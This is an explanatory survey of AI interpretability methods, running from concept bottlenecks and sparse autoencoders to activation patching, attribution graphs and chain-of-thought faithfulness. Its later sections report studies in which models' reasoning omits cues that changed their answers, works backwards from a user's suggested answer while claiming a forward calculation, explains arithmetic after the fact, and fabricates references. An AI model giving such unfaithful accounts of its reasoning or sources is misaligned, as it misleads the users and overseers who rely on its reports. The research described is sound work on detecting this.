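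The relation is closer when a model computes its output from stored cases. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for instance, predicts by combining the labels of the closest training cases, so the cases it displays are the ones it used. Madsen and colleagues describe PRISM, a language model from 2026 that forms each prediction from a small number of learned prototypes, each tied to a group of similar training examples. PRISM shows which prototypes produced a prediction, but the prediction wouldn't necessarily change if the developer removed one of the examples in a group and retrained the model.

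### Simple copies of complicated models

A surrogate is a simple model trained to copy the outputs of a complicated one. LIME fits a surrogate around a single input, but a developer can also fit a short set of rules to the whole model and measure how often the rules match its outputs.

Suppose the surrogate for the small loan model is a single rule that approves anyone whose first number is at least 2.5. Like the model, it refuses the applicant at (2, 1), but it also refuses the applicant at (1, 5), whom the model approves. An applicant at (2, 1) who relied on the rule would try to raise the first number by 0.5 when 1/3 is enough, and would not learn that raising the second number also works.

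Afroogh and colleagues argue that a surrogate can never be fully satisfactory. If it matched the original model exactly, the original would already be readable and would need no surrogate, so any real surrogate must differ from it somewhere. A rule that agrees with the model on 99% of applicants may still be a good summary for an auditor, but an applicant who sees only the rule cannot tell whether they are in the other 1%.

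### Using a readable model from the start

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, concludes that in fields such as healthcare and criminal justice, developers should use models that people can read directly. One such model is a short rule list, which applies the first rule that fits. For example: if the applicant missed a payment this year, refuse; otherwise, if their income is above £30,000, approve; otherwise, refuse. Another is an additive model, which gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

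score = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

A reader can plot each curve and see exactly what a feature contributes. The two-weight model is the simplest case, in which each curve is a straight line. Additive models cannot represent every interaction. For example, no sum of separate curves equals min(x₁, x₂), so the developer would have to add a term that depends on both features.

A readable model is its own explanation, so the explanation cannot misstate the calculation. Rudin warns that explaining black boxes instead may perpetuate bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that the field developed around low-stakes tasks such as online advertising, where an occasional error matters little, whereas one error may be too many in a high-stakes decision. It advises developers to aim for a readable model that is as accurate as the black box. It also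 questions whether a black box is ever necessary for high-stakes decisions, and says that most people never try to build a readable alternative.

The usual reply is that readable models are less accurate. Afroogh and colleagues note that early rule-based AI was readable but limited, and that later models often performed much better using opaque internal representations. The strength of this reply depends on the data. With a table of seven meaningful columns, a developer can build both kinds of model and compare them. Madsen and colleagues cite research showing that very different models often perform equally well on the same task, which makes it more likely that a readable one is among them. In text or images, a single letter or pixel means little by itself, and a short list of rules about pixels would probably be neither accurate nor readable.

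Readability doesn't make a model fair. Wachter and colleagues cite an experiment by Grgic-Hlaca and others in which models that mainly used features people considered fair were slightly more racially biased, and less accurate.

### Predicting through named concepts

A concept bottleneck is meant to make a neural network readable when its raw features are not. The network first estimates a set of concepts that people understand and then calculates its output from those estimates alone. A bird classifier, for example, might estimate whether the beak is hooked and the wings are striped before it names the species. Training requires examples labeled with both the concepts and the final answer. If the last step is a weighted sum, anyone can see how much each concept contributed.

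However, a concept may carry information that its name doesn't reveal, a problem called concept leakage. The estimates are usually numbers between 0 and 1, and training can make small differences between them useful for the final prediction. Madsen and colleagues describe a concept labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. The calculated contribution of "sports" would be numerically correct, but a reader would misunderstand what had influenced the output.

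### Steerling, a language model with built-in explanations

Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion weights and a concept bottleneck. For any passage it writes, a user can see scores for the words in the prompt, contributions from concepts and a list of similar training texts. Madsen and colleagues trained the model to fill in hidden tokens in a text. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill each block in any order.

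The bottleneck needed concept labels for all the training data. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, software merged the tags into 33,732 concepts, and a smaller model then labelled about 11 billion passages. To test whether the concepts made sense to people, Madsen and colleagues showed nine annotators the words most strongly associated with each of 100 concepts. The annotators recognised a clear concept in 55% of their responses and judged 17% to be noise. In a second test, on 34 concepts, raters gave the machine-written names an average of 3.98 out of 5 and human-written names 3.50.

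Just before Steerling chooses a token, the bottleneck splits its internal state into three parts. The score of a possible token y is

score(y) = k · W_y + u · W_y + ε · W_y

where k combines the named concepts, u combines additional concepts that the model formed during training without labels, ε is the remainder, and W_y is the list of output weights for token y. The finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 unlabelled concepts at a time. The sum is exact, but it covers only the last step. It doesn't explain how the rest of the network arrived at the concept values, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim that the whole model is understandable.

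They report that concepts account for about 88% of the scores, rising to 89% after the model learned to follow instructions. This figure includes the unlabelled concepts, so it doesn't show how much of an answer depends on named concepts. To limit leakage, they used the correct concept labels in place of the model's own estimates for part of the training, and penalised overlap between the named concepts and the rest. The measure of overlap rose from 1.55 before instruction training to 2.86 after it, so the separation was weaker in the version that people would talk to.

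Because the concepts are part of the calculation, changing one should change the text. Madsen and colleagues tested this by amplifying individual concepts and having another language model grade the results from 0 to 2. In the model produced by the main phase of training, amplification raised the target concept's average grade from 0.03 to 1.07 but lowered the grade for writing quality from 1.11 to 0.97. Describing the concept in the prompt instead gave grades of 0.91 for the concept and 1.59 for quality. Further training that included such changes raised the grades for amplification to 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for quality.

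Steerling uses Integrated Gradients for the words in the prompt, with the marker for a hidden token as the baseline. This is better than a row of zeros because the model learned to treat the marker as missing information. But Integrated Gradients also runs the model on blends of the marker and the real token, which did not appear in training.

### What Steerling cost and how well it performs

The main training phase covered 1.2 trillion tokens and took about 21 days on 320 A100 processors, or roughly 161,000 processor-hours. A further 150 billion tokens followed. The processor-hours don't include labelling the passages. Madsen and colleagues compared the result with open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation:

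| Model | Average on seven tests, before instruction training | Average on six tests, after instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% | 33.6% |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2% | 27.9% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% | 37.4% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% | not reported |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% | 54.7% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0% | 55.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 51.7% |

Steerling is about a tenth below the average of the other models before instruction training and about a quarter below afterwards. The comparison models date from 2023 to early 2025, so matching them would not have made Steerling competitive with the best models of 2026.

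Steerling also differs from the other models in its data, design and amount of training, so the table can't isolate the bottleneck's effect on performance. Madsen and colleagues measured that effect separately by training smaller models with and without the bottleneck, over a thousandfold range of computation. They conclude that the bottleneck reduces performance only slightly, and that the reduction doesn't grow with model size. This is encouraging for readable language models, but they did not train an eight-billion-weight version without the bottleneck to confirm it.

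### Similar text as a source

Steerling's list of training texts comes from a nearest-neighbour search:

1. The program divides the answer into passages.
2. It runs each passage through Steerling and averages the internal numbers over the tokens.
3. A small network converts this average into the format of an index of the training passages, which a different model produced.
4. The program searches the index, which holds about 11 billion entries, and returns the closest passages.

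In a test with 1,000 passages taken from the index, the search returned the original passage among its top ten results 96.8% of the time. This shows that the search can find a known text, but it doesn't show whether a text influenced an answer.

Madsen and colleagues say that this part of the system retrieves similar text and does not estimate a causal effect. They say that estimating the effect of removing a training example, as influence functions do, would take too much computation at this scale. They add that similarity is sure to reflect how the model itself represents a text only if the same model processes both the answer and the training passages. Steerling's index doesn't meet this condition, so its results also depend on a second model and on the network that converts between the two.

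Experiments can test how often similar texts are also influential, but a list of similar texts cannot show this by itself. For the input (1, 5) in the small model, a search for the two nearest records would return C and D and miss A. Removing A alone changes the score, while removing C or D alone does not.

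## Concepts and circuits inside the model

Steerling's developers built a layer of concepts into the model before they trained it. Most language models have no such layer, so researchers look for concepts in a trained model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Unlike the weights, activations change with every input. In a transformer, each token has its own list of activations, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to its values. Attention layers move information between tokens' lists, while multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each list separately. After the last layer, the model uses the latest token's list to score every possible next token.

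### Probes and concept vectors

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. To find out whether a layer represents the tense of a sentence, a researcher runs the model on sentences labelled past or present, saves the activations h, and fits weights v and a constant b so that

p(past) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v · h + b)))

is close to 1 for the past-tense sentences and close to 0 for the others. The model's own weights stay as they were. If the probe also classifies new sentences correctly, a weighted sum of that layer's activations is enough to recover the tense. Brink and colleagues use a probe to tell whether an answer came from a model's weights or from its prompt.

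A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. Suppose the small loan model receives the applicant's age as a third input and copies all three inputs into a middle layer before it computes

score = 3h₁ + h₂ + 0 × h₃

A probe on the middle layer would recover the applicant's age perfectly from h₃, but the age has no effect on the score because its weight is zero.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced a method in 2018 that also tests whether the output responds to a concept. They called it TCAV, for testing with concept activation vectors. To test whether stripes matter to a classifier's "zebra" score, a researcher collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and fits a linear classifier that separates their activations. The concept vector v is the direction that leads from the random pictures towards the striped ones. For each zebra picture,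 the researcher then calculates the slope of the zebra score in that direction:

S = (gradient of the score with respect to h) · v

The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures with a positive slope. Repeating the procedure with random pictures in place of the striped ones shows what score to expect by chance.

In the loan model, the gradient is (3, 1, 0), so the slope along the age direction (0, 0, 1) is correctly zero. But the vector v depends on the examples. If the older applicants in the sample also tended to have a larger h₁, v could point partly along h₁. The slope would then be positive, even though age still had no effect.

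### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and concept vectors can only find concepts that someone thought to label. It would be simpler to inspect neurons one by one, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these concepts without labels. It is a second, smaller network, which turns the activations h into a long list of features f and then rebuilds h from the features:

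f = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts both sets of weights to minimise

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises active features, so the autoencoder learns to represent each activation with only a few features.

Suppose a layer has two neurons but represents three concepts, as the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The activation (1, 0) could be one unit of the first concept, or two units of the first plus one of each of the others. Both combinations add up to exactly (1, 0), but the penalty is λ for the first combination and 4λ for the second, so training favours the first combination. The penalty also introduces a small error. With λ = 0.1, the loss is lowest at 0.95 units of the first concept instead of 1. To name a feature, researchers look at the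 texts that activate it most.

Autoencoder features have done poorly in comparisons with simpler tools. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried using them to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training data. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes on the original activations, and the team made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested them on several other tasks, such as spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality datasets. The autoencoders looked promising at first, but simple baselines achieved similar results.

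*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a test similar to Adebayo and colleagues' test with scrambled networks, comparing trained autoencoders with versions whose encoder or decoder keeps its random starting weights. When inputs were classified from five features at a time, these versions were only 3–8% behind. Another version, whose decoder could change only slightly from its random start, rebuilt activations about as well as a fully trained autoencoder. Good classification and reconstruction scores are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the concepts a model uses.

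Other studies have reported good classification results with autoencoder features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that these results need not contradict the negative ones, because the studies differ in how they combine features across tokens and which baseline they use. A researcher who already has labels for a concept has little reason to prefer an autoencoder to a probe. Autoencoders may still be worth training when nobody knows in advance which concepts to look for.

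### Activation patching

To find out whether a model uses an activation, a researcher can change it and watch the output. The usual method is activation patching. It is a form of component attribution, which gives each internal part of a model a score for its effect on the output. Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies it to facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate the procedure with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of":

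1. In the clean run, the model processes the original prompt and the researcher saves every activation. The probability of "Seattle" is 0.923.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the tokens of "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. In the patched run, the researcher repeats the corrupted run but replaces the activation at one token and layer with the saved one. The remaining layers then run as normal.
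4. The effect of that activation is the change in the answer's probability:

effect = p(answer | corrupted prompt, restored activation) − p(answer | corrupted prompt)

If restoring an activation raised the probability from 0.001 to 0.462, its effect would be 0.461, half of what the noise had removed. Restoring one layer's activation often has little effect, so researchers usually restore five or ten neighbouring layers together, which makes the location less precise.

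In the loan model, with a clean input of (2, 1, 40) and a corrupted input of (0, 0, 0), restoring h₁ raises the score from 0 to 6, restoring h₂ raises it from 0 to 1, and restoring h₃ leaves it at 0. Patching therefore attributes none of the score to age, even though the probe could read age perfectly.

Patching has some of the same difficulties as feature attribution. The corrupted prompt works like a baseline. If the researcher replaced the Space Needle with another Seattle landmark, the answer would still be "Seattle", and no activation would appear to matter. Interactions between parts can also cause a necessary part to get a score of zero. For min(h₁, h₂) with a clean input of (1, 3) and a corrupted input of (0, 0), restoring either number alone has no effect, although occlusion showed that the output depends on both.

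### From Dallas to Austin

Patching one activation at a time shows which ones matter but not how they work together. An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps between a prompt and an output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) drew such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model Anthropic released in October 2024.

The researchers first built a replacement model that swaps the neurons in the MLP layers for 30 million features. These come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to reproduce what the MLP layers compute. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper, describes the method in detail. The copy is imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add error terms that make up the difference. They then build a graph whose nodes are features and whose arrows are the effects of one feature on another.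 The graph cannot show why attention moved information where it did, because the replacement model reuses the original model's attention patterns. Finally, the researchers delete the weak nodes and arrows and group related features by hand.

For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence or worked out the state first. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for saying a capital and led to "Austin". A more direct route from Dallas to Austin operated alongside this one.

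The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". These results are good evidence that the answer depended on the intermediate step. The changes in the answer are stronger evidence than the changes in other features, because the intervention method guarantees some of the feature changes.

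Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small part of what the model did. The Dallas result therefore shows that a model can reason in two steps without writing them down, but not how often it does.

### Words a model is disposed to say

In July 2026, Anthropic published a cheaper way to read intermediate steps, in Gurnee and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, in this case the slope of each final-layer activation with respect to each activation at an earlier layer. Gurnee and colleagues average these tables over 1,000 prompts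 and over all later positions in the text:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

Here ℓ is the layer, t is the token's position and t′ is the same or a later position. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and then applying the model's output weights gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the readout.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the readout in the middle layers included "spider", a word found in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. In similar swaps on 50 two-step questions, the answer changed to match the new intermediate step in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

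Two further experiments separate the information a model contains from the information it uses. In the first, Gurnee and colleagues built probe directions for the intermediate concepts in 90 questions and split each direction into two parts. The part made up of J-lens directions accounted for about 10–15% of the variance, yet swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers held the concept's J-lens values fixed. Most of what the probes picked up therefore had little effect on the answer.

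The second experiment used passages in languages such as Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the readout whether the model had to name the language or just continue the text. Swapping Spanish for French inside the model made it name the language as French, but it still continued the text in fluent Spanish.

Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations to the "global workspace", a theory from neuroscience in which the contents of consciousness are available to many brain processes at once, but the experiments don't depend on that comparison. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) derive which directions the lens favours, broadly those whose effects stay coherent as they spread through the network. They take no position on whether these directions form a workspace. The lens names only concepts that fit in a single token, it doesn't show how the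 concepts relate to one another, and some readouts make no sense to a human reader.

Replications on other models have had mixed success. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, and two junior researchers reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, but not the experiments on poetry and arithmetic. Their replication appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic invited from outside experts.

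On two-step questions, swapping the answer directly always worked better than swapping the intermediate step. This leaves open the simpler explanation that the direction for France already partly represents Paris, so swapping it changes the answer without a second step. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy to distinguish between the two explanations. In Gurnee and colleagues' experiments on Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate step took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which is evidence against the simpler explanation for that model.

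*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends the lens to longer phrases. Its swaps promoted the intended answer in 27.6–60.9% of trials across five models, while random directions rarely did. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tests models that run the same layers several times, where the success rate for two-step questions ranged from 6% to 52%. Changing an intermediate concept can redirect answers in a variety of models, but its reliability varies widely between them.

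### Where a model keeps a fact

The two-step questions depend on simpler facts, such as that Austin is the capital of Texas. According to Anthropic's summary of the J-lens research, the representations that the J-lens reads are not involved in recalling simple facts. The experimental results are less clear. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the most active J-lens directions from Sonnet 4.5, its score hardly changed on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. But on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, its score fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5.

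Nanda explains the usual account of factual recall with the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At the token "Jordan", the model combines the two names, and MLP layers then add much of what it has learned about him, including basketball and Chicago. This step doesn't use the word "sport", which comes later in the sentence. Later attention layers pick out "basketball". Causal tracing helped establish this account by showing that restoring MLP activations in early and middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, often brings back the correct answer.

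Meng and colleagues used this result to design ROME, a method that replaces one fact with another by changing the weights of a single MLP layer. In GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, they edited layer 6 because tracing effects were on average large around that layer. If a fact is stored where tracing finds it, an edit should work best at that layer.

Hase and colleagues tested this with 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at several layers and then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of them. Their measure of success was

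rewrite score = [ p_after(false answer) − p_before(false answer) ] / [ 1 − p_before(false answer) ]

which is 1 if the edited model is certain of the false answer. At layer 6, edits worked slightly worse for facts with larger tracing effects there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, there was almost no relationship. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

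ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. ROME's high success rate therefore does not fully explain the result. However, the experiments used short English prompts and two fairly small models, and larger models may behave differently.

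An edit can work in a different layer from the one that tracing identifies because each layer adds to what earlier layers have computed. If a network multiplies its input by 3 in the first layer and by 1 in the second, an input of 2 gives 6. Changing the first weight to 6 or the second to 2 would give 12, although only the first layer seems to contain the 3. Hase and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in GPT-J: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They conclude that causal tracing finds where activations carry a fact during a run, which may not be the best place to change it.

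Neither method identifies the texts from which the model learned the fact. In one of Hase and colleagues' examples, an edit changes the model's output to place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. Causal tracing on the edited model could find activations that carry "Sweden", but that answer would come from the edit, not from a training text. For the original answer, "Spain", the trace identifies a token and a range of layers, but not the article or web page the model learned it from.

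## What models say about their own reasons and sources

Tracing a circuit takes a few hours even for a prompt of only tens of words, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). Asking the model to explain itself is much easier, and the reply may contain three kinds of statement.

- A chain of thought is a series of steps that the model writes before its answer. The steps become part of the model's input, so they can change the answer.
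- A justification comes after the answer, so it cannot have changed it.
- A source statement names the place where the model supposedly got a fact, such as a document in the prompt or a paper in the training data.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with shorter sides of 5 and 12 cm. The model might write that the third side is 13 cm and then add up the sides to get 30, so it appears to have used the 13 it wrote. But models sometimes write a wrong value, such as 16, and then use 13 in the sum without correcting the mistake. In that case, the 13 must have come from somewhere other than the written step.

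### Planting a cue

To check whether a chain of thought mentions what influenced the answer, a researcher has to know at least one influence in advance. The hint test supplies one:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a cue that points to a particular wrong option.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to that option.
4. Calculate the share of those cases in which the chain of thought mentions the cue.

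Turpin and colleagues used an early version in 2023 on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct answer always had the same letter. The models often chose that letter for a new question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of reasoning tasks. According to Barez and colleagues, the explanations never mentioned the pattern, even when they gave detailed reasons for a wrong answer.

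Developers later used reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, to train reasoning models to write long chains of thought. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of these models with six kinds of cue. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Chains that left out the cue were longer than those that mentioned it, so a long chain was no sign that the cue had been disclosed. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates of disclosure a little before they levelled off.

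Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with published weights, using 498 questions. The models switched to the cue's option 10,276 times, not counting a cue that only reordered the options and rarely changed an answer. Young scored these cases in two ways: Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain of thought relied on the cue to reach its answer, and a separate keyword search was used with a panel of three other language models for unclear cases.

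| What the cue claimed | Mentioned, by the Claude judge | Mentioned, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |
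| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

A chain that mentions the professor but gives other reasons for choosing the option would pass the keyword search and might fail the judge, which could explain the large gap in the second row. By the judge's count, rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and model size explained little of the variation. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit cues, a broader definition of a mention and possible updates to the model. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare. Young also ran each version of a question only once, so some answers may have changed for reasons unrelated to the cue.

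Many users see only the final answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the chain of thought and the answer separately for words related to the cue. In 55.4% of 10,506 cases, these words appeared only in the chain, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used such words in 93% of its chains and in none of its answers. This doesn't necessarily mean that the models were hiding anything, because the prompt told them to select exactly one option, and a short answer may leave no room for reasons.

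### Incomplete or false

A chain of thought that leaves out the cue is incomplete, but what it does contain may be true. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that the hint test confuses incomplete chains with false ones, since any short text has to compress a computation spread over the whole network. In some of the models tested, more than half of the chains that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. Models also mentioned cues much more often when they had a larger token budget.

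Barez and colleagues agree that a faithful chain need not describe every internal step, but they require it to include every critical cause, such as a cue that changed the answer. This is the better standard for an auditor looking for bias, because a chain could be accurate in every sentence and still omit the influence the auditor needs to find. They estimate that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods depend on the chain being an accurate account of the model's reasoning. The figure is approximate because a language model classified the papers from excerpts.

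Planted cues are also artificial. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in responses to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the function's misleadingly named inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30 responses. They used the same procedure to find unfaithful chains of thought in reasoning models without planting cues.

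Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change their own behaviour. The predictions improved, even for prompts from a new source, but training models to explain their behaviour in their own words gave mixed results. Three tools for reading activations, including sparse autoencoders, did not help another model predict the effects of the edits any better than it could from the transcript alone.

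### When the answer needs the written steps

A chain of thought is stronger evidence when the model cannot do the task without it. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, argues this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It compares the chain to a scratchpad used for tasks that require memory or planning. Someone monitoring a model can learn a lot from a scratchpad even if it doesn't record every influence on the answer.

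Researchers can alter the scratchpad to test whether the model needs it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes two such tests: removing steps shows whether the model needs them, and inserting an error shows whether the rest of the text follows from them. In the triangle example, a researcher could change the written 13 to 14 and let the model continue. A total of 31 would show the model used the written number, while 30 would suggest it didn't. Lanham and colleagues ran such tests on Claude models in 2023 and found that the influence of the written steps varied greatly between tasks.

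Difficulty accounts for some of this variation. A model can follow the cue "the answer is A" without writing anything down, but a cue that requires a long calculation is harder to use silently. Emmons and colleagues found that unfaithful chains mostly occurred on easy tasks. Dhoot replicated this with 11 models from six families. The models often followed simple cues without mentioning them, but did so barely more often than the baseline rate when the cues required computation. These results are reassuring only for tasks that are hard for the particular model, since a more capable one may be able to do the same calculation without writing it out.

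*Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) points out that even when an answer depends on the written steps, the model may also have used information that it never wrote down. The written steps can also misrepresent the order in which the model reasoned. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, in a prompt that mentioned the user had worked out an answer of 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that 5 times 0.8 is 4, but its attribution graph showed that it had worked backwards from the user's 4 to get the 0.8. On an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, the graph matched the written calculation.

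### Explaining addition after the fact

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got there, it described the standard school method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. But in the attribution graph, one pathway estimated that the sum was near 92, while another worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these give 95. The graph is incomplete, so it cannot rule out a carrying step elsewhere, but the pathways it shows were enough to produce the answer.

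Barez and colleagues count this as a failure of chain-of-thought reasoning, but the model wrote its explanation after the answer. If it had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" first, those words could have helped produce the answer. The example is better evidence against trusting explanations given after an answer than against trusting chains of thought.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to develop its own way of adding numbers without writing out the steps. Its explanation, which uses the school method, is therefore a poor guide to how it got 95. The explanation does give a clue to its own origin, probably texts that teach arithmetic, though it doesn't identify any particular text.

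A model's explanation of how it adds may also be a poor guide to how it learned to add. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding 6 and 9 was active in texts that don't teach arithmetic. One was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model could predict the year of publication by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Predicting numbers in such texts could have helped the model learn addition, even though the texts don't show a method.

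### No record of which document taught what

Like the two-weight model, a trained language model contains no record of which document shaped which weight. It can learn to associate a claim with a document's title or web address from the document itself, if they appear there, or from other pages that cite it. When a model names a source, it may be recalling such an association, inferring a likely source from the subject, or inventing one.

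In one of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It named a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When asked about a less well-known researcher, it said it could not confidently name a paper. The graphs suggest that features for a familiar name had suppressed the features that normally lead the model to decline. When Lindsey and colleagues weakened the familiarity features enough, the model declined to answer about Karpathy too.

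Developers can train a model to cite its training documents. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) put an identifier into each of about 100,000 documents containing facts about fictitious people. They trained a model on these documents, then used some of them to teach it to answer questions and give the identifier. The model could also cite documents left out of this second stage if the training data repeated each document with its sentences in a different order. Each fact appeared in only one original document, so the document that supported an answer was also the only one the model could have learned it from. On the web, thousands of pages may state the same fact, so a model trained this way could cite a page that supports its answer but had little influence on it.

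A model may be better able to report whether it used its prompt. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, gave four models a one-sentence document and a question, then asked whether the answer had come from the document or the model's own knowledge. When the document named Paris as the capital of France, the models answered "Paris" and attributed the answer to the document. When the document was about snow, they still answered "Paris" but attributed it to their own knowledge.

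Removing or replacing the document after the answer never changed this report. The researchers then replaced the numbers the model had stored while processing the question and answer with those from a run with a different document. The report switched every time, although the wording of the question and answer was identical. The report therefore depended on these stored numbers rather than on processing the document again.

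Afendulev and colleagues kept only runs in which the original report was the expected one, and they don't claim that such reports are accurate in general. The trace may record only that a relevant document was available. A model that recalled Paris from its weights instead of using the document might still name the document as its source. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's accuracy in tracking where an item came from depends on how the conversation is structured. Accuracy was close to perfect in single trials, but the pattern of results changed after a delay.

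### Invented references

References written from memory show how often a named source doesn't exist. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 passages and asked models to supply it without web search. They looked up each title in four bibliographic indexes:

| Result | All 26 models |
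|---|---|
| No matching paper (fabricated) | 55.4% |
| Real paper, but no identifier that led to it | 12.0% |
| Real paper with a working identifier | 30.9% |
| Model declined | 1.7% |

14.9% of responses were correct in every detail. The five models released in 2026 did better, with 35.3% of their responses fabricated and 31.8% fully correct. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, partly because it declined 52.1% of the requests. It fabricated 21.3% of the references it did supply.

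Many citations of real papers contained false details. Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied a real paper with a working identifier in 76.6% of responses, but listed the authors correctly in only 28.7% of those where the author list could be scored. The usual error was a correct first author followed by invented co-authors. This looks more like a partial memory filled in with plausible names than a lookup in a stored record.

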